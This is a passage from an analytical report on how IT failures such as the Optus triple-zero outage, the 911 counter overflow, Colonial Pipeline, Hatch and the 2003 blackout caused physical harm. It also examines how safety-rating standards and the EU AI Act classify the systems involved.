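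The reported number of deaths linked to the Optus outage has fallen over time. Six days after the outage, *Australia's Optus appoints Kerry Schott to lead independent review* (Thomas) reported four deaths. By the time of the Senate hearing, the press was reporting at least three. The Nightly's *Optus taken to Federal Court by ACMA over deadly triple zero outage* (2026) says that, according to Schott's review, police linked two deaths to calls that did not connect. The early totals, reported before police had investigated, probably included anyone who had died at an address from which a call had failed.

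Two is the best-supported number of deaths, but a link made by police is weaker evidence than a finding about the cause of death. Schott's investigation covered the network, not the medical care of the two people. A coroner would have to determine whether an ambulance would have reached them in time and whether it could have saved them.

### Was it carelessness?

Schott could explain the mistakes only by "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline in following procedures. Optus chairman John Arthur announced that staff the company held accountable would face financial penalties and, in some cases, dismissal, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*.

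In his Surfing Complexity post, Hochstein argues that this explains very little. He says whoever chose "no impact" and "low risk" must have had a reason that seemed good at the time, and that Schott shows no interest in what it was. She also does not explain why Nokia picked the 2022 procedure. She called it "astounding" that engineers overlooked alerts because of the upgrade, but Hochstein points out that alerts are often ambiguous to the people who receive them. He adds that two decisions that contributed to the outage, isolating the firewall and shortening the timer, were attempts to make things safer.

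The claim that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process goes too far. Optus' chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the company's established method began with diverting calls, and Nokia had a more recent procedure available. But the engineers who locked the gateway did follow their instructions, which were wrong. Carelessness is also a poor explanation for why three reviewers missed the same step. They may have checked that the plan matched the written procedure, which it did.

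To find out why the ratings seemed reasonable, an investigator would have to look at changes that went well. The investigator would need to know how many of Nokia's jobs were labelled "no impact", because if nearly all of them were, the label no longer separated risky jobs from safe ones. They would also need to know whether a full engineering review took so long that staff marked changes as urgent to avoid it. If 99 out of 100 alerts during planned work are harmless, engineers will learn to dismiss them, and replacing those engineers won't help because their successors will learn to do the same.

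Schott did identify some deeper causes. Morale at Nokia's offshore centre seemed poor, which she thought might discourage staff from challenging errors. Optus' internal auditors had already found many of the problems but lacked the standing to get them fixed. Hochstein praises Schott's discussion of the contract with Nokia. That discussion is hard to reconcile with Schott's claim that only a lack of care can explain what happened.

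### The case against Optus

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates phone companies, had already imposed an A$12 million penalty on Optus over an outage in November 2023. iTnews' *Optus penalised $12m for Triple Zero failures* reports that 2,145 people could not get through to the emergency service during that outage. Even after the penalty, Optus evidently did not treat every change near its voice gateways as dangerous.

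In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA, took Optus to the Federal Court over the 2025 outage, alleging that the company breached its duties to connect and carry emergency calls on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). This figure is for alleged breaches, not people, so it does not contradict Schott's 455. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, so the total could in theory reach about A$251 million. No judgment or penalty seems to be public yet.

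The case rests on the duty to connect calls, so the court may not need to examine how Nokia and Optus reached their ratings. The regulator came closer to that question in late 2025, when it directed Optus to explain, among other things, how it tests for outages before changing a system, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026).

Another Optus outage blocked 46 emergency calls on 11 September 2026 (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). A hardware failure at an exchange caused this outage, which lasted 76 minutes, compared with almost 14 hours for the one the year before. Optus may have become better at noticing faults, but broken hardware is also easier to notice than a missing step in a plan.

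### The counter that ran out

Emergency calls can also fail without a network change. Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a call-routing hub in Englewood, Colorado, stopped passing on calls to 911, the US emergency number, to 81 call centres in seven states. More than 11 million people lost some or all of their 911 service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls never arrived. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the US communications regulator, the FCC, explains the failure.

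The hub belonged to Intrado, a company that handles 911 calls for phone carriers and local governments. Many call centres still used an older type of phone line, and Intrado's software gave each call on those lines a number in a log. Intrado had designed the software with a maximum log number, which was 40 million according to IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying*. When the count reached that limit, the software stopped assigning lines, and calls to those centres did not go through.

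Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken over at once. But the Englewood software classed its own alarms as "low level", so they did not trigger the automatic switch. Intrado's system administrator had accepted this default setting, and perhaps nobody had ever thought about it. The staff's attention also depended on the classification. The hub produced thousands of minor alarms, which the monitoring system grouped into a summary, and the staff did not realise what they meant.

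Engineers then spent hours wrongly treating the outage as connected to a separate 911 failure in Oregon. They found the real fault at about 6 am and switched to Miami by hand, which restored service almost immediately. Until then, many call centres could not use their usual fallback of sending calls to a neighbouring centre, because the neighbour relied on the same hub.

One company, TCS, found the problem from its own data. It supplied routing instructions for Comcast's internet phone calls and expected each emergency call to produce a request from a call centre for the caller's location. When it received far fewer requests than calls, its system raised an alarm, and the two companies rerouted Comcast's emergency calls. A similar comparison would have exposed the VA's unknown queue.

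Intrado later raised the counter's limit and began checking it every week. It also added an alarm based on the percentage of calls that get through in each 15-minute period. The alarm is the better protection because it works whatever the cause of the failure. Optus could have used a similar alarm for each region. Intrado paid a $1.4 million fine, and CenturyLink, the carrier that had hired it in the worst-affected state, paid $16 million, according to the FCC.

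### When the backup made things worse

BT answers 999 calls in the UK and connects them to the emergency services. When this service partially failed on Sunday 25 June 2023, BT's staff quickly knew that something was wrong, but their first attempt to fix it caused a complete failure.

Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) reports that BT's emergency call service began failing at 6:24 am because of an error in a configuration file on a server. Call handlers' computers restarted whenever a call came in, and some calls dropped as the handlers transferred them. BT could not find the cause, so after about an hour it tried to move the service to its backup system. The instructions were poor and the team had little experience of the process, and the first attempt failed because someone made a mistake. For more than an hour, nobody in the country could get through. The second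 attempt worked, but the backup struggled with the number of calls, and normal service did not return until 4:56 pm.

Switching to a backup is itself a change to a live system, and staff usually make it under pressure. BT had never rated or rehearsed the switch as that kind of change. Ofcom, the UK regulator, found in its *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) that BT had no clearly defined and tested procedure for a failure of the emergency call service and no adequate backup. BT's fine was £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because it admitted liability and settled.

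Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed, about 30 times as many as in the Optus outage, but the emergency services confirmed no case of serious harm. One reason may be that many people got through when they tried again. The failed attempts came from 12,392 callers, so at least 87% of those callers had only one failed attempt, though some of them may have given up instead of trying again.

The other reason may be that Australia looked harder for harm. Its rules require carriers to check on people whose emergency calls fail, and Optus was penalised partly for not making 369 of these checks after its 2023 outage. The FCC wrote that apparently nobody had died in the American outage. But officials at some call centres in northern California learned that callers had failed to reach them only when FCC investigators contacted them four months later.

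## How IT failures stop or disturb physical plant

An IT failure can stop or disturb a pipeline, port or power station in three ways. Operators may shut down a plant that still works because they can't tell whether an intruder has reached its controls. A plant may be unable to function without business data, such as the orders that determine where its product goes. Or an action on an IT system, such as an update or a restart, may change the behavior of control equipment connected to it over a network.

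Each route needs a different remedy. Cutting every cable between the office and the plant would stop an office update from reaching a pump, but a plant that needs the day's orders would have to get them some other way.

The shipping company Maersk lost business data in 2017, when malware called NotPetya wrecked much of its office IT. Tim Conway of SANS, quoted by Utility Dive, said the company had no trouble with its crane controls or ships but didn't know what was in the containers. A port can't make much use of working cranes if it doesn't know which containers to lift. Maersk reinstalled more than 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

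### Why Colonial stopped its pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline case is harder to classify. The company's 5,500-mile system carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide encrypted files on its business network. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee a month later that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 am and alerted a control-centre supervisor, who ordered a halt. By 6:10 am the whole pipeline was shut.

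Colonial said it had taken systems offline "to contain the threat". Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said three days after the attack that the company had acted partly to keep the ransomware from spreading to the OT network. She would not say whether Colonial had found malware there, according to S&P Global (2021).

CNN and the newsletter Zero Day reported instead that Colonial stopped pumping because the attack had disabled its billing system. Colonial could have kept pumping fuel without that system but could not have calculated its invoices automatically. Jonathon Monken, a former security official at a grid operator, said in *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked* (Vasquez and Behr, 2021) that a pipeline company that loses its commercial systems may not know where all its deliveries are going, and so can't be sure that anyone will pay for them.

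Colonial denied that financial risk influenced the decision, and several facts support the denial. The order came from a control-room supervisor and took effect within about 75 minutes, which left little time to consider billing. Colonial also restarted the pipeline before it had fully restored its invoicing, as far as Vasquez and Behr could tell from its statement. On 18 May, after the restart, another IT outage briefly blocked some communications with the companies that ship fuel through the pipeline, and Colonial said deliveries continued.

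Colonial said it kept its IT and OT networks strictly separate and had not thought there was a "high risk" of direct harm to the OT network, but it took five days to begin the restart. Eric Cole, a security consultant quoted by Utility Dive, argued that the company could have been running again within 24 to 48 hours if the attackers really had stayed out of the OT network.

Fear of the ransomware spreading explains why Colonial shut down better than trouble with orders and billing does. The trouble with orders and billing might help explain why the shutdown lasted so long, although checking the control systems for intruders also takes time. Colonial's public statements don't establish how much each contributed.

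Security specialists also disagreed about whether Colonial needed to stop the whole system. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy told S&P Global that a company with a clear view of its control network could shut down one asset or section instead. Siemens Energy had invested in such a product, but his point is sound. Nicholas Friedman, a risk consultant, suggested that Colonial might have had good monitoring and seen something that justified a full shutdown. Chris Strand, a compliance officer at another security company, thought Colonial had no clear way to judge how severe the infection was without stopping everything.

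The supervisor's decision at 5 am to stop the pipeline was probably right even if there was only a one in 50 chance that the intruders had reached the controls. Fuel depots and filling stations hold stocks, so a stoppage of a few hours hardly affects drivers, while an intruder who can operate pumps and valves might burst a pipe. By the third or fourth day the stocks are running down, and each further hour does much more harm. A company therefore needs a quick way to find out whether intruders have reached its controls, because without one a sensible precaution can lead to a week-long shortage.

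### Running a pipeline by hand

Colonial paid the attackers about $5 million within hours, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Utility Dive, though Blount later gave the figure as $4.4 million. The decryption tool they sent was so slow that the company kept using its own backups. Colonial operated one line, from North Carolina to Maryland, by hand for as long as local stocks lasted, and began restarting the pipeline on 12 May.

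Controllers normally run a pipeline from a central room, where screens show the pressure at each station and commands start pumps or move valves many miles away. To run it by hand, a company has to send people to the stations and have them coordinate by phone or radio. Fuel moving through a long pipe has a lot of momentum, so if someone closes a valve while a station upstream is still pumping, the pressure between the two climbs and can split the pipe.

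US safety rules therefore require pipeline companies to test and verify an internal communication plan for manual operation. In May 2022 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which enforces those rules, alleged that Colonial had not done this at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey, and proposed a fine of $846,300. It based the allegation on inspections in 2020, the year before the attack. PHMSA argued that, as a result, Colonial took an "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart, which risked damaging the pipeline and prolonging the delay, and that this worsened the shortage.

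Colonial replied publicly that it had restarted safely within five days and had run parts of the system by hand before that. Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that advises energy companies, published the fullest legal criticism of the case, *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The firm points out that the rule requires a communication plan but does not require a company to run a complex pipeline without its control computers, which may not be practicable. It adds that keeping a pipeline shut is the safe choice while an outsider might be able to seize the controls, and that the fine could push companies to restart too soon. The firm also suspects PHMSA of using its safety powers to punish Colonial for a fuel shortage.

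The firm is right about the limits of the rule, but PHMSA's central allegation falls within them. A company that decides to keep its pipeline shut can still be at fault for never having tested how its stations would communicate. The claim about the shortage is much weaker. PHMSA wrote of a "potential" for delay. To show an actual delay, it would need to estimate when Colonial could have restarted if it had rehearsed well. Colonial ran part of the system by hand, but that is not good evidence that it could have run all 5,500 miles that way.

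The notice only opened a penalty case. It set out probable violations and a proposed fine, which a company can contest before the agency makes a finding.

The attack released no fuel from the Colonial pipeline, according to Vinson & Elkins. Its documented effects are a fuel shortage, panic buying at filling stations, and an average petrol price of $3.03 a gallon, above $3 for the first time in six years. A longer shortage could have injured people, because ambulances and home carers need fuel too, but no investigation seems to have linked a death to this one. Under the grades of evidence used for the hospital cases, Colonial counts as disruption without a documented injury.

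### Database work on a live pipeline

An earlier pipeline accident shows why operators might refuse to run a pipeline without computers they can trust. On 10 June 1999, a petrol pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington. The control-room computers had stopped responding just before the rupture, so staff could not relieve the pressure. The fuel ran into a creek and caught fire, killing two children and an 18-year-old and injuring eight other people. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, cites the accident as an example of a deadly unintentional computer failure.

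The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that shortly before the accident someone had been adding records to a database on the computers the controllers were using to run the pipeline. The board concluded that if the computers had kept responding, the controller could probably have prevented the rise in pressure. It listed the practice of doing database work on the live system as part of the probable cause.

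Other failures mattered at least as much as the slow computers, which would have been harmless on a sound pipe with working valves. An excavator had damaged the pipe years earlier, and the company had not inspected the damage properly. A safety valve was badly set up, and another valve had been closing by itself for months.

Even so, Bellingham provides the firmest evidence of bodily harm in these plant cases, because an independent investigation named the computer work as a contributing factor in three deaths. The computers were operational technology (OT), but the task was ordinary database administration, and whoever approved it apparently treated it as such. A badly written database change that would have slowed down a report on an office system made the controls unavailable while the pressure was rising.

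### The water level at Hatch

A software update on an office computer stopped a reactor at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed the update on a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to synchronize data between the two systems, but when the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system.

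According to Krebs, safety systems then wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, and shut the reactor down. The plant's owner said the safety systems had worked as designed and that nobody was in danger. Unit 2 was out of service for 48 hours.

This account has become the standard one, but the plant's own report from the day of the shutdown contradicts part of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) reproduces what the plant told the regulator about two and a half hours afterwards. The reactor had lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces water as it boils off to drive the turbine. The water level really did fall, and the measurements in the notice are specific:

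| Water level in the reactor, relative to the instruments' zero mark | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 inches above | The reactor shut down automatically |
| 35 inches below | Two emergency systems started pumping water in |
| About 60 inches below | The lowest level reached |
| About 150 inches below | The top of the fuel, which the water still covered |

The plant also reported the emergency systems' start as a "valid" actuation, the regulator's term for a response to real conditions rather than a false signal. So the safety systems seem to have measured the water level correctly.

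The notice said the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation and did not mention a software update. The two accounts are consistent if the reset disturbed equipment that supplies the reactor with water. This is quite likely, because the office computer collected chemical data and a plant of this type purifies its water on the way back to the reactor. If the purification controls suddenly received zeros, they might well have closed valves and cut off the flow.

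The difference affects how serious the event was. If safety systems had misread missing data, the reactor would have shut down needlessly with plenty of water in it. In the version the plant reported, an office update led to a real loss of cooling water, which emergency pumps had to replace. The water stayed about 90 inches above the fuel, a wide margin, but one of the two emergency systems began to oscillate and operators had to control it by hand. Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, told Krebs that every automatic shutdown tests the safety systems and always carries a chance that something will go wrong.

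A spokeswoman for the plant's owner said technicians had already discovered that the business and control systems were communicating in both directions but had not yet fixed it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that the software would synchronise the two machines, or that restarting one would reset the other. To that engineer, the job was a routine update to a monitoring computer, and a low consequence rating would have seemed obvious. Afterwards the plant physically removed the network connections between the servers.

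Most IT faults at nuclear plants don't shut down the reactor. The regulator's report covers two other faults from the same day. At Vermont Yankee, a telephone failure cut the control room's dedicated line to the regulator, but staff had other phones. At Turkey Point in Florida, control room displays stopped updating, restarting them didn't help, and the plant lost its automatic data link to the regulator. Both reactors stayed at full power. In each case the failed system only carried information to people, whereas the computer at Hatch could also write data back.

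Network traffic can disturb equipment even when it carries no wrong values. Krebs describes how the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shut down in August 2006 after two pumps that circulate water through the reactor failed. A flood of traffic on the plant's internal network had locked up the pumps' controllers. The traffic came from inside the control network, so a firewall between the office and the plant would not have stopped it.

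### The alarm program that stopped without warning

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A US–Canadian task force investigated, and its final report in 2004 emphasized the failure of an alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

The program ran on control-room computers, so it counts as OT. It was meant to show operators a message and sound an alert when something on the network changed, but it could not open a switch or protect a power line. Separate devices on the lines did both, and they worked. The program was more like the VA's scheduling queue than a pump controller, and it failed in much the same way as the queue.

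At 2:14 pm the program went into a loop and stopped processing alarms, and a backlog built up. The manufacturer later traced the fault to a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program try to change the same data at almost the same moment. At 2:41 pm the main server failed. A backup server took over with the program still stuck, and failed 13 minutes later.

The server failure triggered an automatic message to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the machine by 3:08 pm and believed they had fixed the problem. The restart got the servers running again but didn't restore the alarms. The IT staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through, and the operators didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

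Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to some of them. Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three major lines touched trees and switched off automatically. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, heating them further. Other companies phoned to ask about faults, but the operators saw no alarms and gave the calls too little weight, as Optus' call centre later did with the calls from its five customers. An operator didn't tell the IT staff that the alarms had failed until about 3:42 pm.

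The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, might also have caught the problem. Its software estimated the state of the whole network every few minutes and checked whether it could survive losing another line. Earlier that day, an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to correct some bad data, then forgotten to switch them back on. The software was not working properly again until 4:04 pm. The collapse began about two minutes later, and most of it was over by 4:13 pm.

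It is unclear whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout. The task force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the collapse would probably have stopped it from spreading. Alarms would have given the operators the chance to do this, but they would have had to black out many customers deliberately, in less than an hour, on a network they had believed was basically healthy that morning. The task force also blamed untrimmed trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network, and weak support from the regional coordinator, so the alarm failure was one of several contributing factors.

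A control room can guard against this kind of fault cheaply by generating a test alarm every few minutes and alerting staff through a separate system if the alarm doesn't appear.

### How many people the blackout killed

The power went out in New York City at about 4:10 pm, on a day when temperatures were above 90°F (32°C), according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The outage affected 55 million people in all. It stopped air conditioning, lifts, traffic lights, the electric pumps that raise water to upper floors, and medical equipment in people's homes. The department estimates that 7.6% of the city's households, and nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods, include someone who uses such medical equipment. A person who depends on an oxygen machine may be harmed as soon as its battery runs out.

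Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, estimated how many extra people died in the city. They used a Poisson model, a standard method for counts such as deaths per day. The model first predicts how many deaths a day should have, given the season and the weather. It then adds a marker that equals one on the days of the blackout and zero on all others:

log(expected deaths) = usual level for the season and weather + *b* × blackout

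Fitting the model to the data gives an estimate of *b*. Because the equation uses logarithms, a *b* of 0.22 would mean about 25% more deaths than usual. Adjusting for the weather is essential because hot days kill people even when the power stays on.

Deaths from disease rose by 25% and accidental deaths by 122%, about 90 extra deaths in all. That total is plausible. If the city normally had 150 deaths a day, five of them accidental, those increases would add about 85 deaths over two days. On those assumptions, only about a dozen of the extra deaths were accidental and the rest were from disease. A count based on death certificates that mentioned the blackout would have missed most of the extra deaths.

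Anderson and Bell also checked whether the blackout had only hastened deaths that would have occurred within a few days anyway. If so, deaths should have dipped below normal soon afterwards, but they stayed slightly high for the rest of August. Their evidence on this point is stronger than that from the study of Medicare patients in hospitals hit by ransomware, which found no clear increase after 30 days.

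The estimate is limited because it relies on a single blackout. The marker for those two days captures everything unusual about them, including anything unrelated to the power loss. Ordinary daily variation would not easily explain dozens of extra deaths, but the exact number is uncertain, particularly for accidents.

Later blackouts have also been linked to increases in deaths, though smaller ones. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites research linking smaller New York outages between 2002 and 2014 to 2 to 6% increases in deaths. The Iberian blackout, on 28 April 2025, began with trouble controlling voltage on the grid, so it is evidence about how blackouts affect people, not about IT. The study attributes about 160 deaths to it, in addition to the seven that Spanish officials confirmed. Most of the 160 were recorded one or two days after the blackout.

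*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's routine monitoring of deaths and found 147 more than expected over three days, an increase of 4.2%. The 95% range runs from 35 fewer deaths to 330 more, so the increase across the whole population could be due to chance. It was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, who had 94 extra deaths (range 63 to 125). New York's death rate rose much more during its outage, possibly because that outage came in a heatwave and lasted more than a day in parts of the city, while Spain's lasted about ten hours in mild spring weather.

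The figure of 90 is an estimate of deaths from the blackout in one city, and the alarm program's failure was only one cause of the blackout. No calculation can divide those deaths between the software error and the untrimmed trees, since the blackout might not have happened without both. But a consequence rating doesn't require that division. Anyone rating FirstEnergy's alarm program before August 2003 needed to consider what could happen if it failed on a hot afternoon when the lines were already in trouble, including a blackout that could kill people hundreds of miles away.

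## How existing rules rate a system, and what they leave out

Several laws and standards require organisations to rate their systems by the harm a failure could do, and most rank death as the most severe harm. But a system whose failure could kill someone can still get a low rating, or none, because each law or standard covers only certain systems or only certain ways a failure can cause harm.

### US federal systems

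US federal agencies, including the VA, rate their computer systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. National security systems are exempt. The agency considers three kinds of loss:

- **Confidentiality:** someone sees information they have no right to see.
- **Integrity:** someone changes or destroys information without authority.
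- **Availability:** people can't reach or use the information when they need it.

The agency rates the likely effect of each loss as low, moderate or high. Low includes minor harm to people, moderate includes significant harm that doesn't threaten life, and high includes loss of life. An agency that thinks a scheduling system could kill a patient can therefore rate it high.

To rate a whole system, the agency lists the types of information on it, rates each type, and takes the highest value for each kind of loss. For availability, with *n* types of information:

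system's availability rating = max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant's control system that holds sensor data and routine administrative records. Losing the integrity or availability of the sensor data would have a high impact, so the whole system rates high on both, regardless of the administrative records. A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the system's overall level at the highest of its three ratings (confidentiality, integrity and availability), and that level determines the minimum security controls. NIST also publishes SP 800-60, a catalogue of information types with a suggested starting level for each.

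Taking the highest value prevents an average from hiding a few dangerous items. But the formula includes only information on the system. Suppose a hospital keeps medication orders on one system and usernames and passwords on a separate login server. The login server holds no medical information, but if doctors can't open the orders without logging in, losing the server is as dangerous as losing the orders.

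A footnote in FIPS 199 deals with part of this problem by requiring password files and network routing tables to have the same protection as the most critical user information on their system. This helps if the agency counts the login server and the medication orders as one system, but not if it counts them as two. The login server's rating can therefore depend on how the agency draws the boundaries between its systems.

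SP 800-60 also tells agencies to consider raising a system's rating when other systems depend on it. This is the right correction, but agencies make it by judgement after calculating the rating, and they can make it only if they know about the dependency.

FIPS 199 leaves out running programs too. It acknowledges in another footnote that they need protection, but omits them "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information ratings already cover the worst case. The VA's unknown queue tests that assumption. Nobody changed or destroyed the lost orders without authority, so their integrity was intact by the standard's definition. Schedulers couldn't use the orders, which was arguably a loss of availability, but someone rating availability is more likely to imagine an outage than a program that files orders in the wrong place.

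Congress had asked for a common scale that every agency could use, and NIST wanted consistent reports from all of them. A method that required a complete map of dependencies would have been more accurate, but many agencies would probably never have finished the map.

### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, starts from a hazard. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation would arise and decide how often they can tolerate an accident. The ratio gives the highest acceptable chance that the safety function fails when it is needed:

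acceptable chance of failure = tolerable accidents per year ÷ dangerous situations per year

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate a burst tank once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2:

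| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as most emergency shutdowns. The last column applies to functions in frequent or constant use.

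IEC 61508 requires a company to treat ordinary software that shares equipment with a safety function as safety-related, unless the company can show that a failure of that software could not cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. A similar burden of proof at Bellingham would have required the pipeline company to show that database work could not freeze the control computers. The standard also says that if a company hasn't designed a control system as a safety system, it may not claim that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

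These requirements do little for people who depend on what the equipment supplies, because the standard normally counts an unnecessary shutdown as a safe failure, even at a waterworks or power station.

Reducing dangerous failures can make unnecessary shutdowns more common. If a plant has two sensors and either can shut it down, the plant is still protected when one breaks. But if each sensor gives a false alarm once every 10 years, the plant will shut down unnecessarily about once every five years.

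The narrow focus makes engineering sense because a small, separate safety system is much easier to test thoroughly than all the software in a plant. It stays small only if engineers keep other functions out of it. The same approach can work with AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report that covers putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. For example, a simple pressure switch can stop a pump whatever the AI does. Office systems rarely have anything similar, although the check that revealed the 2014 911 outage, which compared calls with location requests, came close.

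### Medical software

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, puts software into three classes. In Class A, a software failure can't lead to an unacceptable risk of injury. In Class B, it could lead to a non-serious injury, and in Class C, to a serious injury or death. Higher classes require more detailed design and testing.

The manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an undiscovered bug, so the rating depends on the consequences of failure. Since a 2015 amendment, however, the manufacturer may consider protections outside the software, including hospital procedures. If staff would report dangerous results by phone whenever the screen failed, the software might qualify for a lower class. The lower class would be a mistake if the phones used the same network as the screen, as they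 did in Ireland's health service.

More basically, the standard applies only to medical devices. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for "administrative support of a health care facility" from the legal definition of a device. Its examples include billing, appointment schedules and laboratory workflow. A scheduling failure harmed the VA patient whose psychiatric appointment nobody booked, and much of the delay after the Synnovis attack came from a failure of laboratory workflow.

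The exemption followed a 2014 report by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and two other federal agencies. The agencies judged that administrative functions such as billing and scheduling posed little or no risk to patients, and wanted to concentrate oversight on riskier products. Most faults in scheduling software probably do pose little risk, since a patient who gets the wrong time usually phones to change it, but a fault that silently drops patients at risk of suicide is much more dangerous.

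The 2016 law also exempts many electronic patient records and programs that display test results, but the FDA can bring these back under its rules if it finds that they are reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It cannot do this for administrative software. A record system like the VA's contains both kinds of function, so the FDA's authority over a fault that loses an order could depend on which part of the program failed.

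England's rules have a wider scope, covering health IT systems whether or not they are medical devices. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. Manufacturers and user organisations must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. For each hazard, staff rate how badly a patient could be hurt and how likely that is, then combine the two ratings in a table to get a risk score.

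This comes closest to the question that mattered in Columbus. A team that had to list the ways a scheduling system could hurt a patient might well have thought of a missed appointment that nobody follows up. The team would then have had to record a safeguard, such as a daily count of patients awaiting a call.

The English approach relies on an estimate of likelihood, so an optimistic guess can lower the score of a hazard that could kill. IEC 62304 avoids such estimates for software failures. The English approach is also built around products made for health care, so the makers of firewalls, login servers and security software such as CrowdStrike's Falcon don't normally write a clinical safety case. A hospital can list the loss of these systems as a hazard in its own log, but the people who maintain the network may never see that log.

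### The EU's definition of a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk. Companies can still sell and use them, but the systems must meet requirements, including ones on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The Act doesn't apply to conventional software, so it would not have covered the VA's queue or Intrado's counter, but it becomes relevant as companies hand such work to AI.

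Much depends on whether a system is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines this as a component "which fulfils a safety function" for a product or AI system, or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" the health and safety of people or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to them.

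*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes. The consequence-based route could include systems that seem unrelated to safety, and a rule would have to include such systems to cover many of the hospital and telephone cases.

The infrastructure entry in Annex III of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for use as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure", of road traffic, or of the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not list hospitals. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, a system qualifies only if it "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure", for example by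 detecting dangerous behaviour, stopping equipment or supervising another safety system.

On that reading, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a data centre is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets, predict network load or optimise a network are not. The draft says one excluded type of traffic software may affect "the availability of services" but is "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes".

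The Optus outage shows the problem with this reasoning. The firewall work damaged no equipment, and all the harm came from losing a service. A separate entry in the annex classifies AI as high-risk if it ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. So a program that decides which caller gets the first ambulance would be high-risk, but one that reconfigures the network carrying the calls probably would not.

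The draft is also inconsistent about indirect harm. It classes one AI system for controlling traffic lights as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. It is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to a phone network, where a malfunction could block calls for an ambulance.

The amended law may be broader than the draft guidelines. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as performance, efficiency or convenience, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". The Commission published its draft before that wording came into force, and guidelines can't override the law. A court could therefore decide that an AI system that routes emergency calls is a safety component after all.

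The draft covers some systems that only give people information. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft's high-risk examples include AI that monitors power loads and stability by looking for anomalies in grid data. An AI version of FirstEnergy's alarm program would probably count as high-risk.

Two other conditions could exclude dangerous systems from the high-risk category. The European Commission counts an infrastructure system as high-risk only if a member state has formally designated the organisation using it as critical. The same tool at a smaller, undesignated water company would be exempt, even if its customers had no other supply. The draft also tells companies to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. That is sensible if the backup works, but BT's first attempt to switch its 999 service to the backup failed.

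### Security software and other exceptions

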